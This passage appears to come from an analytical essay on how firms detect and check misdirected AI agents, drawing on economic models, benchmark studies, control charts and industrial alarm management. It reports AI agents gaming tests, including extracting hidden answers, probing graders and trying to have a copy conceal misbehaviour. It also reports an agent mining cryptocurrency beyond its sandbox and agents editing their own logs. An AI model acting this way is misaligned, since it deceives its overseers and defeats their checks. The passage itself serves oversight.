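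The range just below the threshold is perhaps more worrying. When ψ is between about 0.0167 and 0.020, zero diversion is an equilibrium, but so are outcomes with a lot of diversion. An economy could run for years without any diversion even though the same agents, with the same objectives, could also sustain a much worse outcome. Its good record would therefore be little help in assessing that outcome.

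The table's last column helps show whether an owner would notice the diversion. AI capacity contributes a modest part of output in this example, so when agents divert 35% of that capacity, output falls by only 8%. When they divert 3%, output falls by 0.6%, which most firms would attribute to an ordinary bad month. Every firm in the model also has the same shortfall, so an owner who compared results with a competitor's would see nothing unusual.

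Pinter uses the example to show that several outcomes are possible, and its numbers are not a forecast. The common loss destroys 99% of output, and even the best of the three outcomes has a 14% chance of that loss.

Pinter looked for more plausible values by giving four language models a questionnaire about an imaginary economy of 10,000 software firms over one year. Each model answered it three times. In every case, the central answers gave a single equilibrium, with between 1.01% and 6.63% of capacity diverted and a probability of common loss between 0.10% and 1.33%. The shared risk increased the share of capacity diverted by at most 0.126 percentage points.

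These are language models' opinions, not measurements. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and acknowledges that the low diversion is largely an input. The respondents estimated how much capacity agents would divert if there were no shared risk. Their central answers ranged from 1% to 6.5%, and the model then added a little. The respondents also disagreed on what counts as diversion. Some had in mind an agent gaming tests inside its own firm, and others an agent interfering with systems that many firms share. They also supplied 36 scenarios, and the two gravest imply common-loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%. The exercise supports the conditional claim that the feedback is too weak to matter if agents are only slightly misdirected and common losses are unlikely.

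### Whose side the agent is on

In this model, price discipline works without anyone having to notice misdirected behaviour, because profit is part of the agent's own objective and a rise in the value of useful work therefore changes what the agent does. If profit were not part of the objective, the left side of the condition would be zero, and the agent would divert everything, however valuable the useful work became. Bostrom's paperclip machine is such an agent.

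Pinter says one reason profit might matter to an agent is that the firm's revenue may pay for its computing time. Many current agents probably have roughly this mix of aims, since developers train them to do the job and also to score well. Even so, the model assumes a fairly mild fault. It also rules out complete diversion by assuming that firms can produce nothing without useful AI, which makes the last useful unit enormously valuable. But a paperclip factory could produce without AI by putting people back at the burners.

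Pinter also considers a single controller that runs the agents of many firms, as when several factories rent from one supplier. Such a controller is large enough to affect wages and the shared risk. It gains from diversion because lower wages offset part of its clients' lost business, but it also loses more because diversion endangers all of its clients at once. Either effect can be larger, so relying on fewer suppliers could raise or reduce diversion. This result also assumes that the controller's objective includes its clients' profits.

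### How much checking an owner will buy

The model is more realistic when owners can pay for verification, by which Pinter means checks that make the score harder to earn without doing the work. Hidden tests are an example, since an agent cannot tune its code to tests it has never seen. In the model, more verification lowers ψ, and each additional unit costs more than the last.

In one worked example, owners buy enough verification to cut the weight of the score by more than half, and their agents still divert 37% of capacity. The owners stop there because further checking would cost more than the profit it would recover, just as the paperclip maker did with the electricity. The parameters are invented, so the 37% is not an estimate for real systems, but the example shows that a sensible owner can knowingly tolerate a large diversion.

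Pinter finds that people would not necessarily be better off if every firm verified more. When all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, the firms compete for workers, and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, so some of the diversion returns. No single owner takes this into account, because one firm's hiring does not change the wage. Owners would buy slightly too much verification if there were no common loss. When there is one, more verification also makes the disaster less likely, and that benefit may or may not outweigh the wage effect.

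If all firms shift a little spending from AI capacity to verification, useful output does not suffer, diversion falls, and the common loss becomes less likely. People are better off as long as there is a common risk to reduce and the feedback is not too strong. A firm choosing between more computing power and better tests will therefore tend to buy slightly too much computing power, even if it judges its own interests perfectly.

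### Costs that fall on other people

The reason for that bias is simple and does not depend on Pinter's equations. Imagine a mill that makes the factory's steel wire and runs a large furnace under AI control. Each year there is a 1% chance that a fault in the controller causes an accident, which would cost the mill $10 million and other people $90 million. A monitor that halves the chance costs $300,000 a year. The yearly saving is

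for the mill: 0.5% × $10 million = $50,000

for everyone together: 0.5% × $100 million = $500,000

The monitor's total benefits exceed its cost by $200,000 a year, but the mill would lose $250,000 a year by buying it, so it declines. Competition makes this worse, because a mill that bought the monitor out of decency would have to charge more for its wire than competitors without one. The same pressure that leads mills to cut waste would lead it to drop the monitor.

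Agents that work through software can easily cause costs of this kind. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face bore part of the cost, although it had no say in how OpenAI ran its evaluation. Damage can also spread through systems that many organisations share. Pinter cites a study in which 759 of 2,232 American hospitals had network disruptions after a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike. That case did not involve misdirected AI, but it shows that one supplier's mistake can affect many organisations.

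Making the mill pay for the harm it does to others would change its decision. The monitor is worth buying if an accident would cost the mill at least $60 million, because half a per cent of that is $300,000. Full liability would raise that cost to $100 million, which is more than enough in principle.

In practice, two things reduce what the monitor saves the mill. The first is the difficulty of proving who caused the damage, as with social media. If the neighbours can prove only half the time that the mill's controller was to blame, the mill expects an accident to cost it $55 million. The monitor then saves it $275,000 a year, and the mill still declines it. The second is that a firm cannot lose more than it has. If everything the mill owns is worth $40 million, others bear any damage beyond that, and the monitor saves the mill only $200,000 a year. Narayanan and Kapoor raise an extreme version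 of this worry, in which the company running the AI is so large that its eventual bankruptcy might bring down civilisation too.

Compulsory insurance deals with the second difficulty better than the first. An insurer covering the full $100 million would have to charge at least $1 million a year without the monitor and $500,000 with it, and the mill would buy the monitor to get the discount. But the insurer must be able to tell that the monitor is running and that it halves the risk, so somebody still has to measure how well oversight works. A law could also require the monitor.

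Narayanan and Kapoor accept most of this. They list industries in which competition made safety worse, including American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. They explain it in the same way, saying that firms could push the cost of poor safety onto others, while customers and workers could not easily judge the safety of a product or workplace. They are more hopeful about the remedy, because they think competition stops eroding safety once regulation makes firms bear the costs. The history supports them, but steamboats and meatpacking plants harmed many people before regulation came.

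Firms can also install too much AI because they don't bear all of its costs. Each owner in Pinter's model treats the shared risk as fixed because one firm's capacity barely changes it, but the firms' combined capacity changes it considerably. In one example, firms stop adding capacity when the last unit costs 0.200 and brings its owner the same amount, but that unit is worth only 0.141 to society. Society would be best off with about 14% less capacity. Pinter also finds an exception in an economy that makes both software and devices. More AI in device-making can make software relatively scarce and raise its price, and the software agents then divert less. Whether firms install too much or too little AI can therefore depend on the industry.

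### When it pays not to check

Checking may also become the expensive part of the work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which do not get cheaper in the same way. Some work therefore costs almost nothing for a machine to do but is too expensive for anyone to check.

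Catalini and colleagues use this to explain which products caught on first. Chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code produce output that a person can judge in seconds. Longer and more consequential tasks can't be judged so quickly. For these, they argue, it becomes "privately rational" for a firm to deploy a system without verifying it, because the firm keeps the gains while other people carry much of the risk.

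This can happen without anyone being foolish. Suppose an agent drafts supply contracts for $2 each, and each draft is worth $60 to the firm. A lawyer would charge $100 to check one. One draft in 50 contains a mistake that costs the firm $1,000, or $20 per draft on average. Unchecked drafts therefore earn the firm $38 each, while checked drafts would lose it $42 each even if the lawyer caught every mistake, so the firm will not check them. Suppose each mistake also costs other people $3,000, or $60 per draft. The firm and these people together are then $22 worse off per draft than if the firm had never used the agent, although the firm still records a steady profit.

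A firm's decision to deploy an AI system without checking it is right for everybody, however, unless the losses from mistakes fall on others or the firm has misjudged those losses.

Firms can also check only some of the work. The lawyer could read one draft in 50, which would add an average of $2 per draft. Nearly all the mistakes would still get through, but over time the owner would learn how common they are and whether they are becoming more common. Sampling is much less useful against a rare but enormous loss, because the sample will probably never include the mistake that causes it.

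Much depends on whether verification has to stay expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor point to formal verification, in which a mathematical proof shows that a program meets its specification. Programmers now use it on code written by AI. Where it works, a computer can do the checking, but a person still has to judge whether the specification matches what the owner wanted. Catalini and colleagues warn against using AI to verify AI, because the two may share blind spots, which leads to false confidence. That is a good reason to be cautious about a checker built on the same model as the agent, but a weaker reason to be cautious about a different kind of tool.

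Catalini and colleagues also worry about where future checkers will come from. People learn to judge contracts or code by first doing a lot of routine work on them, and firms automate this work first. The paper calls the result the "Missing Junior Loop". A firm that kept training juniors would pay for the training, and a rival could then hire them away. The supply of people who can verify could therefore be neglected in the same way as the mill's monitor.

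One reply is that businesses buy systems that reliably do what they ask, rather than raw power, and a system can't do this unless the buyer can direct it. Modern cars are far more powerful than early ones and also far safer. If buyers of AI want the same combination, a supplier that neglects control will lose sales. Catalini and colleagues partly agree. They advise companies to treat verification as a source of value, and think it may become the advantage that competitors find hardest to copy.

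Cars also show the limits of this reply. Drivers pay for good brakes because brakes protect them, but few would have paid extra for a catalytic converter, which mostly benefits people outside the car. Carmakers fitted converters widely only after governments limited exhaust fumes. Likewise, a factory owner choosing between two agents will pay for the one that follows instructions about steel and electricity, but has much less reason to pay extra for one that is careful with a supplier's computers.

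## Which faults show up in what is measured

A supervisor can react only to a fault that leaves a record. In the paperclip factory, a scale at the gate weighs the steel and the power company meters the electricity, but nobody records how springy each clip is or what condition the inside of the furnace is in. An AI system could ruin the clips' springiness and the inside of the furnace without changing any number the owner sees.

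Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that sensing gives only a partial picture, so people should choose what to sense based on their goals. Records can also be distorted, too coarse or too late. A monthly power bill is both coarse and late, because it combines the electricity use of every machine in the building and arrives weeks after the electricity was used.

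In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) list observability as one of four factors that determine whether people can step in before an accident. They rate it from 0, for a complete black box, to 5, for a system whose relevant workings anyone can easily understand. The same furnace controller could score 4 for its electricity use and 0 for its effect on the furnace lining.

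### The trace each kind of fault leaves

The table shows where each of the four kinds of misdirected behaviour would probably appear in the factory's records.

| Kind of fault | Budgets | Output counts | Quality checks | Physical sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible waste | Higher bills | Normal, or unsold stock | Normal | Higher power use |
| Breach of a written limit | Usually normal | Usually normal | Normal unless the breach spoils the clips | A reading past the limit, if a sensor covers it |
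| Good score without the intended result | Normal or better | Better | Normal unless a check covers what the score leaves out | Mostly normal |
| Observation-dependent behaviour | May differ between audited and other weeks | May differ in the same way | Good when an inspector is there | Differ between audited and other hours, if the sensors always run |

Small amounts of waste can take a long time to show up. Suppose monthly power bills have a standard deviation of 5% of their average. A controller that adds 20% to the bill stands out in the first month. If it adds 2%, the owner has to average many bills to see it. The average of n bills has a standard deviation of 5%/√n, so the extra 2% equals two standard deviations only after 25 months. Small diversions in Pinter's model were hard to notice for the same reason.

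A meter on each furnace would make the fault much easier to see. If the faulty furnace normally uses a tenth of the plant's power, an extra 2% on the whole bill is an extra 20% on its own meter, which an engineer could notice within a month.

A sensor can detect a breach of a written limit only if it is in the right place. A temperature sensor near the furnace door may miss overheating at the far end. For a software agent, the equivalent of the sensor is a log of its commands, but an agent with enough access can edit that log. Records that the agent can't edit are safer. For example, firewall alerts revealed that ROME, an experimental agent, had started mining cryptocurrency during its training.

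An AI controller that behaves differently when observed may leave evidence that nobody looks for. For example, an engineer who compared a year of furnace readings from audit days and other days might find that the furnace runs 15 degrees hotter when no auditor is there. This comparison works only if the controller reacts to the auditor rather than the sensor itself, because every reading would otherwise be taken under observation.

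### Why a fault that raises the score survives

The machine that cuts the clips could have either of two faults. The first jams the cutter every hour and lowers the count by 5%, so a supervisor asks about it the same day. The second makes the machine produce thin, springless clips faster, which raises the count by 5%. In that case the supervisor has no complaint to investigate, and the manager may copy the settings to the other machines. If engineers keep tuning the controller to raise the count, each round is likely to make the second fault worse.

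Williams and Yampolskiy suggest a tripwire that switches an AI off if it scores much higher than expected, since it has probably tampered with the score. That would catch a controller that reports more clips than the machine can physically cut, but not a 5% rise, because the owner bought the controller hoping for one.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a recent test of AI agents, shows how a visible score can favour the wrong system. The researchers gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft. On 21 of the tasks, they could score the finished work both on cases the models could use while working and on hidden ones. On a 100-point scale, the work scored 18 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones, and the gap in physical engineering was 13 points.

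Most of the gap between visible and hidden scores can arise without cheating, because a design can fit the examples too closely. A buyer who sees only the visible score can't tell which happened. Gemini 4 Argon had the largest gap, 35 points, and would have ranked fifth instead of eighth on visible scores. In one task, GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter that runs them. About one software attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

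Asking the models to estimate their hidden scores didn't help much either, because their estimates were on average 21 points too high. Cole and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that were hard for leading models, so the figures may be worse than in routine engineering.

### When the score leaves something out

Careful owners also end up with incomplete scores. Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly. His example of a proxy measure is clicks on social media. An algorithm can increase them by finding posts that people like, but he argues that it will also learn to make people's clicking more predictable.

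In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out mathematically what happens when a machine keeps improving an incomplete score. They assume that:

- the owner values several things and always prefers more of each;
- resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one thing means less of another;
- the score rises with some of these things and ignores at least one;
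- the machine keeps going until it has pushed the score as high as possible;
- changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the owner;
- at least one ignored thing can get very bad before it reaches its minimum.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" first proves that if the machine settles into a final state, everything the score doesn't measure is at its lowest possible level. If any of these things were above its minimum, the machine could give up a little of it in exchange for more of something the score measures. This alone may not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable.

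The main theorem adds the last two assumptions. If an ignored thing can fall far enough, continued optimisation eventually takes the true value to the owner below any chosen level, however low. The result does not depend on the machine's method or on any intent to harm. In the paper's example of a content recommendation system, the designers care about four things but score only two. Whichever two they choose, the true value rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting point.

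The mill that makes the factory's wire could have the same problem. Suppose it heats 400 tonnes of wire a week, using 500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity per tonne at $0.10 per kWh. Every Monday the furnace takes 12 hours to warm up, because heating it faster cracks its ceramic lining. The warm-up uses 4,000 kWh an hour, which costs $400.

The mill scores its controller on energy per tonne, and nobody measures the lining. The controller finds that it can improve its score by shortening the warm-up. If it cuts x hours, the extra wear costs 50x² dollars a week, so the mill's true weekly gain in dollars is

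400x − 50x²

| Hours cut | Energy per tonne (the score) | Electricity saved per week | Extra wear per week | True gain per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 kWh | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | 480 kWh | $800 | $200 | $600 |
| 4 | 460 kWh | $1,600 | $800 | $800 |
| 8 | 420 kWh | $3,200 | $3,200 | $0 |
| 10 | 400 kWh | $4,000 | $5,000 | −$1,000 |

The score improves in every row, but the true gain peaks at four hours and then falls. Because the early gains are real, the owner would have good reason to trust the controller.

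A new lining costs $260,000 and normally lasts five years, so ordinary wear costs $1,000 a week. Cutting ten hours raises total wear to $6,000 a week, so the lining lasts about 43 weeks. The energy report would show a 20% improvement until the furnace failed.

This loss is serious but, unlike the one in the theorem, limited, because the controller can't cut more than 12 hours. Cutting all 12 would cost the mill $2,400 a week, plus any production lost when the furnace fails. A controller that stopped at four hours would do no harm. The theorem is therefore most worrying for a system that keeps searching for improvements and has wide freedom in how to make them.

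Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that one way to avoid the loss is to hold constant everything that the score ignores. The mill could fix the warm-up at 12 hours and let the controller improve other settings, so that any better score is a real gain. But the engineers would have to know what to hold constant, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is difficult when the list is long and partly unknown.

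The other way is for the owner to keep revising the score so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. If the mill added the cost of wear to the score, the controller would stop at four hours. The paper proves that such revisions can keep improving the true value, as long as the machine doesn't waste resources or change things too quickly for people to react. However, the owner in this version of the model sees the whole state of the world before each revision, including what the score ignores, which isn't possible at a mill where nobody inspects the lining.

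### When people must recognise the cheating

The same test results can mean very different things depending on whether somebody recognises the cheating in them. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

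METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face.

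| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't regard any of the estimates as a robust measurement, partly because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks. If nobody had recognised the cheating, the test would have produced only the highest figure. Even the lowest figure may be too high, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success.

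METR found it reassuring that people had detected this behaviour, since this suggested they would also detect something worse. But like Bostrom, it warned that a later drop in misbehaviour could mean models had learned to evade detection. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

Cheating can also account for most of an apparently good result. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI examined 3,810 runs in which agents had passed a test. They looked for deliberate cheating that affected the grade or was meant to. The highest rates were on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents have to change real software projects. Some project files still contained the history of later changes, including the programmers' own solution, which agents could copy.

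On 49 tasks that Anthropic's models had passed, the share with at least one cheating pass rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for the later Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for the next model, Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the share on 104 tasks rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for the next model, GPT-6 Astra.

The fall doesn't prove that the newer models are more honest. Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the project history and the internet. A model that stops cheating on a task may also fail it, which removes the task from the count. These removed tasks explain only a small part of Anthropic's fall, because Fable 5 had cheated on 67% of the tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed.

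The cheating was hard to recognise reliably. Language models did most of the judging, and when two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand, they disagreed about whether the pass was legitimate in five of them. Loopholes were also hard to fix. In one task the researchers blocked access to the solution in the project history, and repeating the original commands no longer worked. But when agents tried the task afresh, one attempt in seven read a copy of the protected test elsewhere in the files.

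An owner can't apply a cheating rate from one of these tests to a factory. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% to 13.9% for different models. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting does not predict what it does in another. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore advises against pooling the rates. It recommends that researchers state what opportunity the model had to cheat, how they judged cheating, and whether the cheating continued after they closed the loophole.

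AI may not yet be much help in designing better measures. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful.

### Checks that a false score cannot easily satisfy

A factory has an advantage over a programming test because the weight of steel that comes in must equal the weight that goes out as clips and scrap, plus any increase in stock. Engineers call this a mass balance.

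Suppose a good clip weighs one gram, and in one month the factory takes in 100 tonnes of steel, scraps 2 tonnes and ends with the same stock it started with. It has then turned 98 tonnes into clips, enough for 98 million good ones. If the optical counter shows 110 million, either the counter is wrong or the average clip weighs only 0.89 grams. To hide this, the controller would have to falsify the weight of the steel or scrap, or the stock count, as well as inflating the optical count. That is hard if the scales aren't connected to the controller and a person counts the boxes.

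Energy use gives a similar check. Even in a perfect furnace, heating a tonne of steel to 700 °C takes roughly 120 kWh. If the log shows 400 tonnes heated to that temperature but the meter shows only 40,000 kWh, something is wrong, because the job needs about 48,000 kWh.

Customers are another check, though a slow one. Software agents face some external checks too. If an agent orders steel, its orders have to match the bank statement and the deliveries, and a cloud company bills for the computing time it uses. But a mass balance can't be used to check a contract or a piece of code.

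Testers can get some of the same protection by separating the measurement from the system. In *OWE-Bench*, a separate program with its own clean copy of the checking code graded the finished work. Cole and colleagues found attempts to exploit the tests in 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%), and tampering with the grader never raised a score. Eight attempts earned some credit until the researchers set their scores to zero, so people still needed to look at the runs.

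Physical checks also have limits. If the factory can weigh its steel only to within 1%, about a tonne a month could disappear unnoticed. A balance is also better at exposing false records than bad decisions. It would not reveal the fault in the mill's controller, which falsified nothing because energy use really did fall, or in a springless clip, which weighs as much as a good one.

To catch these faults, somebody has to think of inspecting the product or equipment directly. Both of the checks needed here are cheap. A technician could bend 50 clips from each day's output. If a tenth of the clips had no spring, the chance of picking 50 good ones would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The mill could inspect its lining whenever the furnace is cold.

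### How many conditions a supervisor must tell apart

A check may show that something is wrong without showing what to do about it. Williams and Yampolskiy mention the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where two pressure gauges gave conflicting information and added to the confusion.

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby studied the general problem in the 1950s. Under his law of requisite variety, as Chin and colleagues explain it, a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it will face. For example, a heating system that works in mild weather but not in a blizzard has too few responses.

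If two conditions produce the same reading, a supervisor has no basis for treating them differently. Supervisors must therefore be able to tell apart at least as many conditions as need different responses.

Suppose the mill's furnace can be in four conditions:

- everything is working, so the supervisor should leave it alone;
- a temperature sensor has drifted and needs replacing;
- the lining has worn out with age and needs replacing;
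- the controller is sacrificing the lining for a better score and needs a new score or a tighter limit.

A single lamp that shows green or red allows at most two different responses, so the supervisor will get at least two of the four conditions wrong. If all four are equally common, the supervisor will be right at most half the time. Two lamps have four combinations, which is just enough if each combination corresponds to one condition.

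Extra instruments help only if they distinguish conditions that the existing ones can't. A hundred thermometers won't reveal a worn lining if it produces the same temperature as a new one. Cole and colleagues found something similar when they gave agents an extra hour on two tasks and told some of them to check every change against the visible cases. Those agents were more cautious, leaving their work unchanged in 18% of runs compared with 3% for the others, but they scored no better on the hidden cases.

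The checks also have to be frequent enough, and somebody has to use the results. Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that measures the temperature only once a year. They also distinguish what a control system can do from what it will do. For example, a camera inside the furnace doesn't help catch faults if nobody looks at the pictures.

A supervisor needs less information if one response is safe in every case. If the mill can return to manual control for $500, the supervisor can switch the controller off whenever something looks wrong, without knowing which fault has occurred. But the fault still has to look different from normal operation, and in the energy report the controller that is destroying the furnace looks better than any the mill has used before.

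## From an alarm to the right explanation

No supervisor can read every furnace temperature or every command an agent issues, so most monitoring systems raise an alarm when a reading crosses a threshold. A person must then work out what caused the alarm. A factory can be good at flagging faults and bad at explaining them, or the reverse.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the mill's furnace averages 700 °C when healthy, and its hourly readings vary around that average with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. An alarm set at 704 degrees would go off about four times a day with nothing wrong. An alarm set at 716 degrees would almost never give a false alarm, but if a fault raised the average by 4 degrees, the alarm would take about a month to go off. No setting avoids both problems, because a healthy furnace and a slightly faulty one produce many of the same readings.

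The usual compromise in industry is the control chart, which the American physicist Walter Shewhart developed in the 1920s. It has limits three standard deviations above and below the average, which for this furnace means 712 and 688 degrees. If the readings follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, each one from a healthy furnace has a 0.27% chance of falling outside the limits. JMP, a maker of statistical software, works out what this means for false alarms:

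1 / 0.0027 ≈ 370

A healthy furnace therefore sets off a false alarm about once every 370 readings. Statisticians call this figure the average run length, which SAS defines as the expected number of samples taken before the chart signals.

If a fault raises the average by one standard deviation, to 704 degrees, the upper limit is only two standard deviations away, and each reading has a 2.28% chance of crossing a limit. The chart then takes on average 1/0.0228, or about 44 readings, to signal, which is nearly two days. In about one case in ten, it would still not have signalled after 100 readings.

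A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, finds small shifts faster because it adds up the evidence from successive readings. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a reading exceeds the normal average. After each reading, the chart updates a running total C:

new C = the larger of 0 and (old C + z − k)

It signals when C exceeds a limit h. A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5. In a healthy furnace, z averages zero, so C tends to lose half a point per reading and keeps returning to zero. After an upward shift of one standard deviation, C gains half a point per reading on average and reaches 5 in about ten readings. A second total detects downward shifts in the same way.

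With these settings, SigmaXL, another software maker, calculates an average of 465.44 readings between false alarms and 10.38 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* also gives 465 readings between false alarms. The table compares the CUSUM chart with fixed limits of different widths. All the figures are averages for independent, normally distributed readings, with the CUSUM starting from zero.

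| Method | Readings between false alarms | Readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation | Readings to detect a shift of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits at 2 standard deviations | 22 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Limits at 3 (the usual control chart) | 370 | 44 | 2.0 |
| Limits at 4 | 15,800 | 740 | 6.3 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5 and h = 5 | 465 | 10 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM gives fewer false alarms than the usual control chart and still detects the small shift four times as fast. The control chart is slightly faster for a large jump, so some plants run both. Engineers can also give the CUSUM a head start by setting its total to 2.5 instead of zero, which is useful just after a repair, when the fault may still be there. SigmaXL calculates that this cuts the time to detect the small shift to 6.35 readings but makes false alarms slightly more frequent, at one per 430 readings.

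In a real furnace, temperatures taken five seconds apart are nearly the same, so the readings are not independent and the figures in the table no longer hold. The charts also need a fixed baseline. If the mill recalculated the average every month from its latest readings, a controller that drifted slowly enough would never look unusual.

Both charts signal improvements as well as deteriorations. If the mill had charted its energy use per tonne, the controller's savings would probably have triggered an alarm long before the lining failed. But an engineer who investigated might well have recorded the savings as a success and reset the chart to the new average.

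### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a company runs software agents on 10,000 tasks a day, and in ten of these runs the agent does something its owner did not intend. The company's detector catches 90% of the faulty runs and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
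| Sound runs | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| All runs | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

Only nine of the 109 alarms, about 8%, are real. The detector wrongly flags a small share of the sound runs, but there are 999 times as many sound runs as faulty ones. If each alarm takes 20 minutes to investigate, the company needs four or five people working full time, and they will spend over 90% of their time on sound runs.

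Catching more faults would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real. A detector that caught all ten faulty runs would raise 110 alarms, of which ten were real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would help much more, leaving about 19 alarms, nearly half of them real. In practice the company would probably also catch fewer faults, since making a detector less sensitive usually reduces both false alarms and real detections.

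Another option is to run a second, different detector on the flagged runs. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it passes on about eight of the nine real alarms and only one of the 100 false ones. That leaves nine alarms a day, which one person can investigate properly, but about one more real fault a day is missed. If the two detectors make the same mistakes, the second one doesn't remove any of the false alarms.

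As the agents improve, a larger share of the alarms is false. Suppose the developers improve the agents until only one run in a million is faulty, which at this company means one every 100 days. The detector still wrongly flags 1% of the sound runs, so the company's staff would investigate about 10,000 false alarms for every faulty run. A reviewer would be right to assume that any given alarm was probably false. Staff may also struggle to stay attentive through so many false alarms, which is a separate problem.

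A company can reduce the number of false alarms by finding out what they have in common. If 60 out of 100 come from a nightly backup that moves large amounts of data, an engineer can tell the detector to ignore that pattern. The staff then have more time for the other alarms, but the company can no longer catch an agent that copies data in the same way.

### The alarms at Milford Haven

Industrial plants had this problem long before AI agents. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Liquid had been flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid eventually overwhelmed the pipework to the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas, and a pipe broke.

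The staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guide from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator. In the last eleven minutes, the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to read, understand and act on each one.

According to HSE's short summary of the case, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the screens did not give operators the overviews of the process they needed, and the number of alarms made their response less effective. The valve reading was also wrong, so an operator who checked it would have had a reason to look elsewhere. A mass balance would have helped, because more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. HSE also blames attempts to keep the unit running when the staff should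 have shut it down.

Such floods happen partly because alarms have become very easy to add. ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), a training presentation from a company that sells industrial control systems, explains that until the 1970s each alarm took up space on a wall panel and took an engineer time to install, so somebody had to justify it. An engineer can now add one with a click. The old panel also showed everything at once, which let operators recognise a fault by the pattern of lights, while a modern screen shows only part of the plant at a time.

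ABB compares the alarm limits in two widely used documents, the international standard IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users. Both allow an operator about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after something goes wrong. Under IEC 62682, ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms should also make up less than 1% of the total. At Milford Haven the final rate was about 250 alarms per ten minutes. A related guide, the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), helps firms manage the number of critical alarms per operator hour, which they can track as an early sign of trouble.

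These limits don't account for how many of the alarms are real. If the company's 109 alarms from 10,000 agent runs arrived evenly over 24 hours, there would be one about every 13 minutes. That rate would be acceptable, but about 100 of the alarms would still be false.

HSE therefore asks that, in addition to a low alarm rate, every alarm should be useful to the operator, have a defined response, and come early enough for the operator to carry it out. To achieve this, firms go through their alarms one at a time and ask what the operator should do about each. They remove any for which nobody can name a response, such as a notice that a pump has stopped as planned. They also reserve the highest priority for very few alarms, under 1% of the total in ABB's scheme, so that operators don't learn to ignore it.

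ABB reports that this sort of review at an Egyptian gas plant cut alarms from 400 to 8 per ten minutes over several months, and shutdowns from 25 to 6 a year. ABB led the work and picked the example, and no similar plant was left unchanged for comparison, but such a large drop in alarms is hard to attribute to luck.

The method works best for faults that engineers can list in advance. An alarm for "lining too hot" can have a defined response, such as reducing the burners and calling maintenance. Defining a response is much harder when an alarm means only that an agent's behaviour is unusual, because the right action depends on the cause.

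### The ROME case

A team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba had to answer that question about its own agent, ROME, which writes software and carries out other tasks on a computer. The team trained ROME partly through reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt was supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains any damage.

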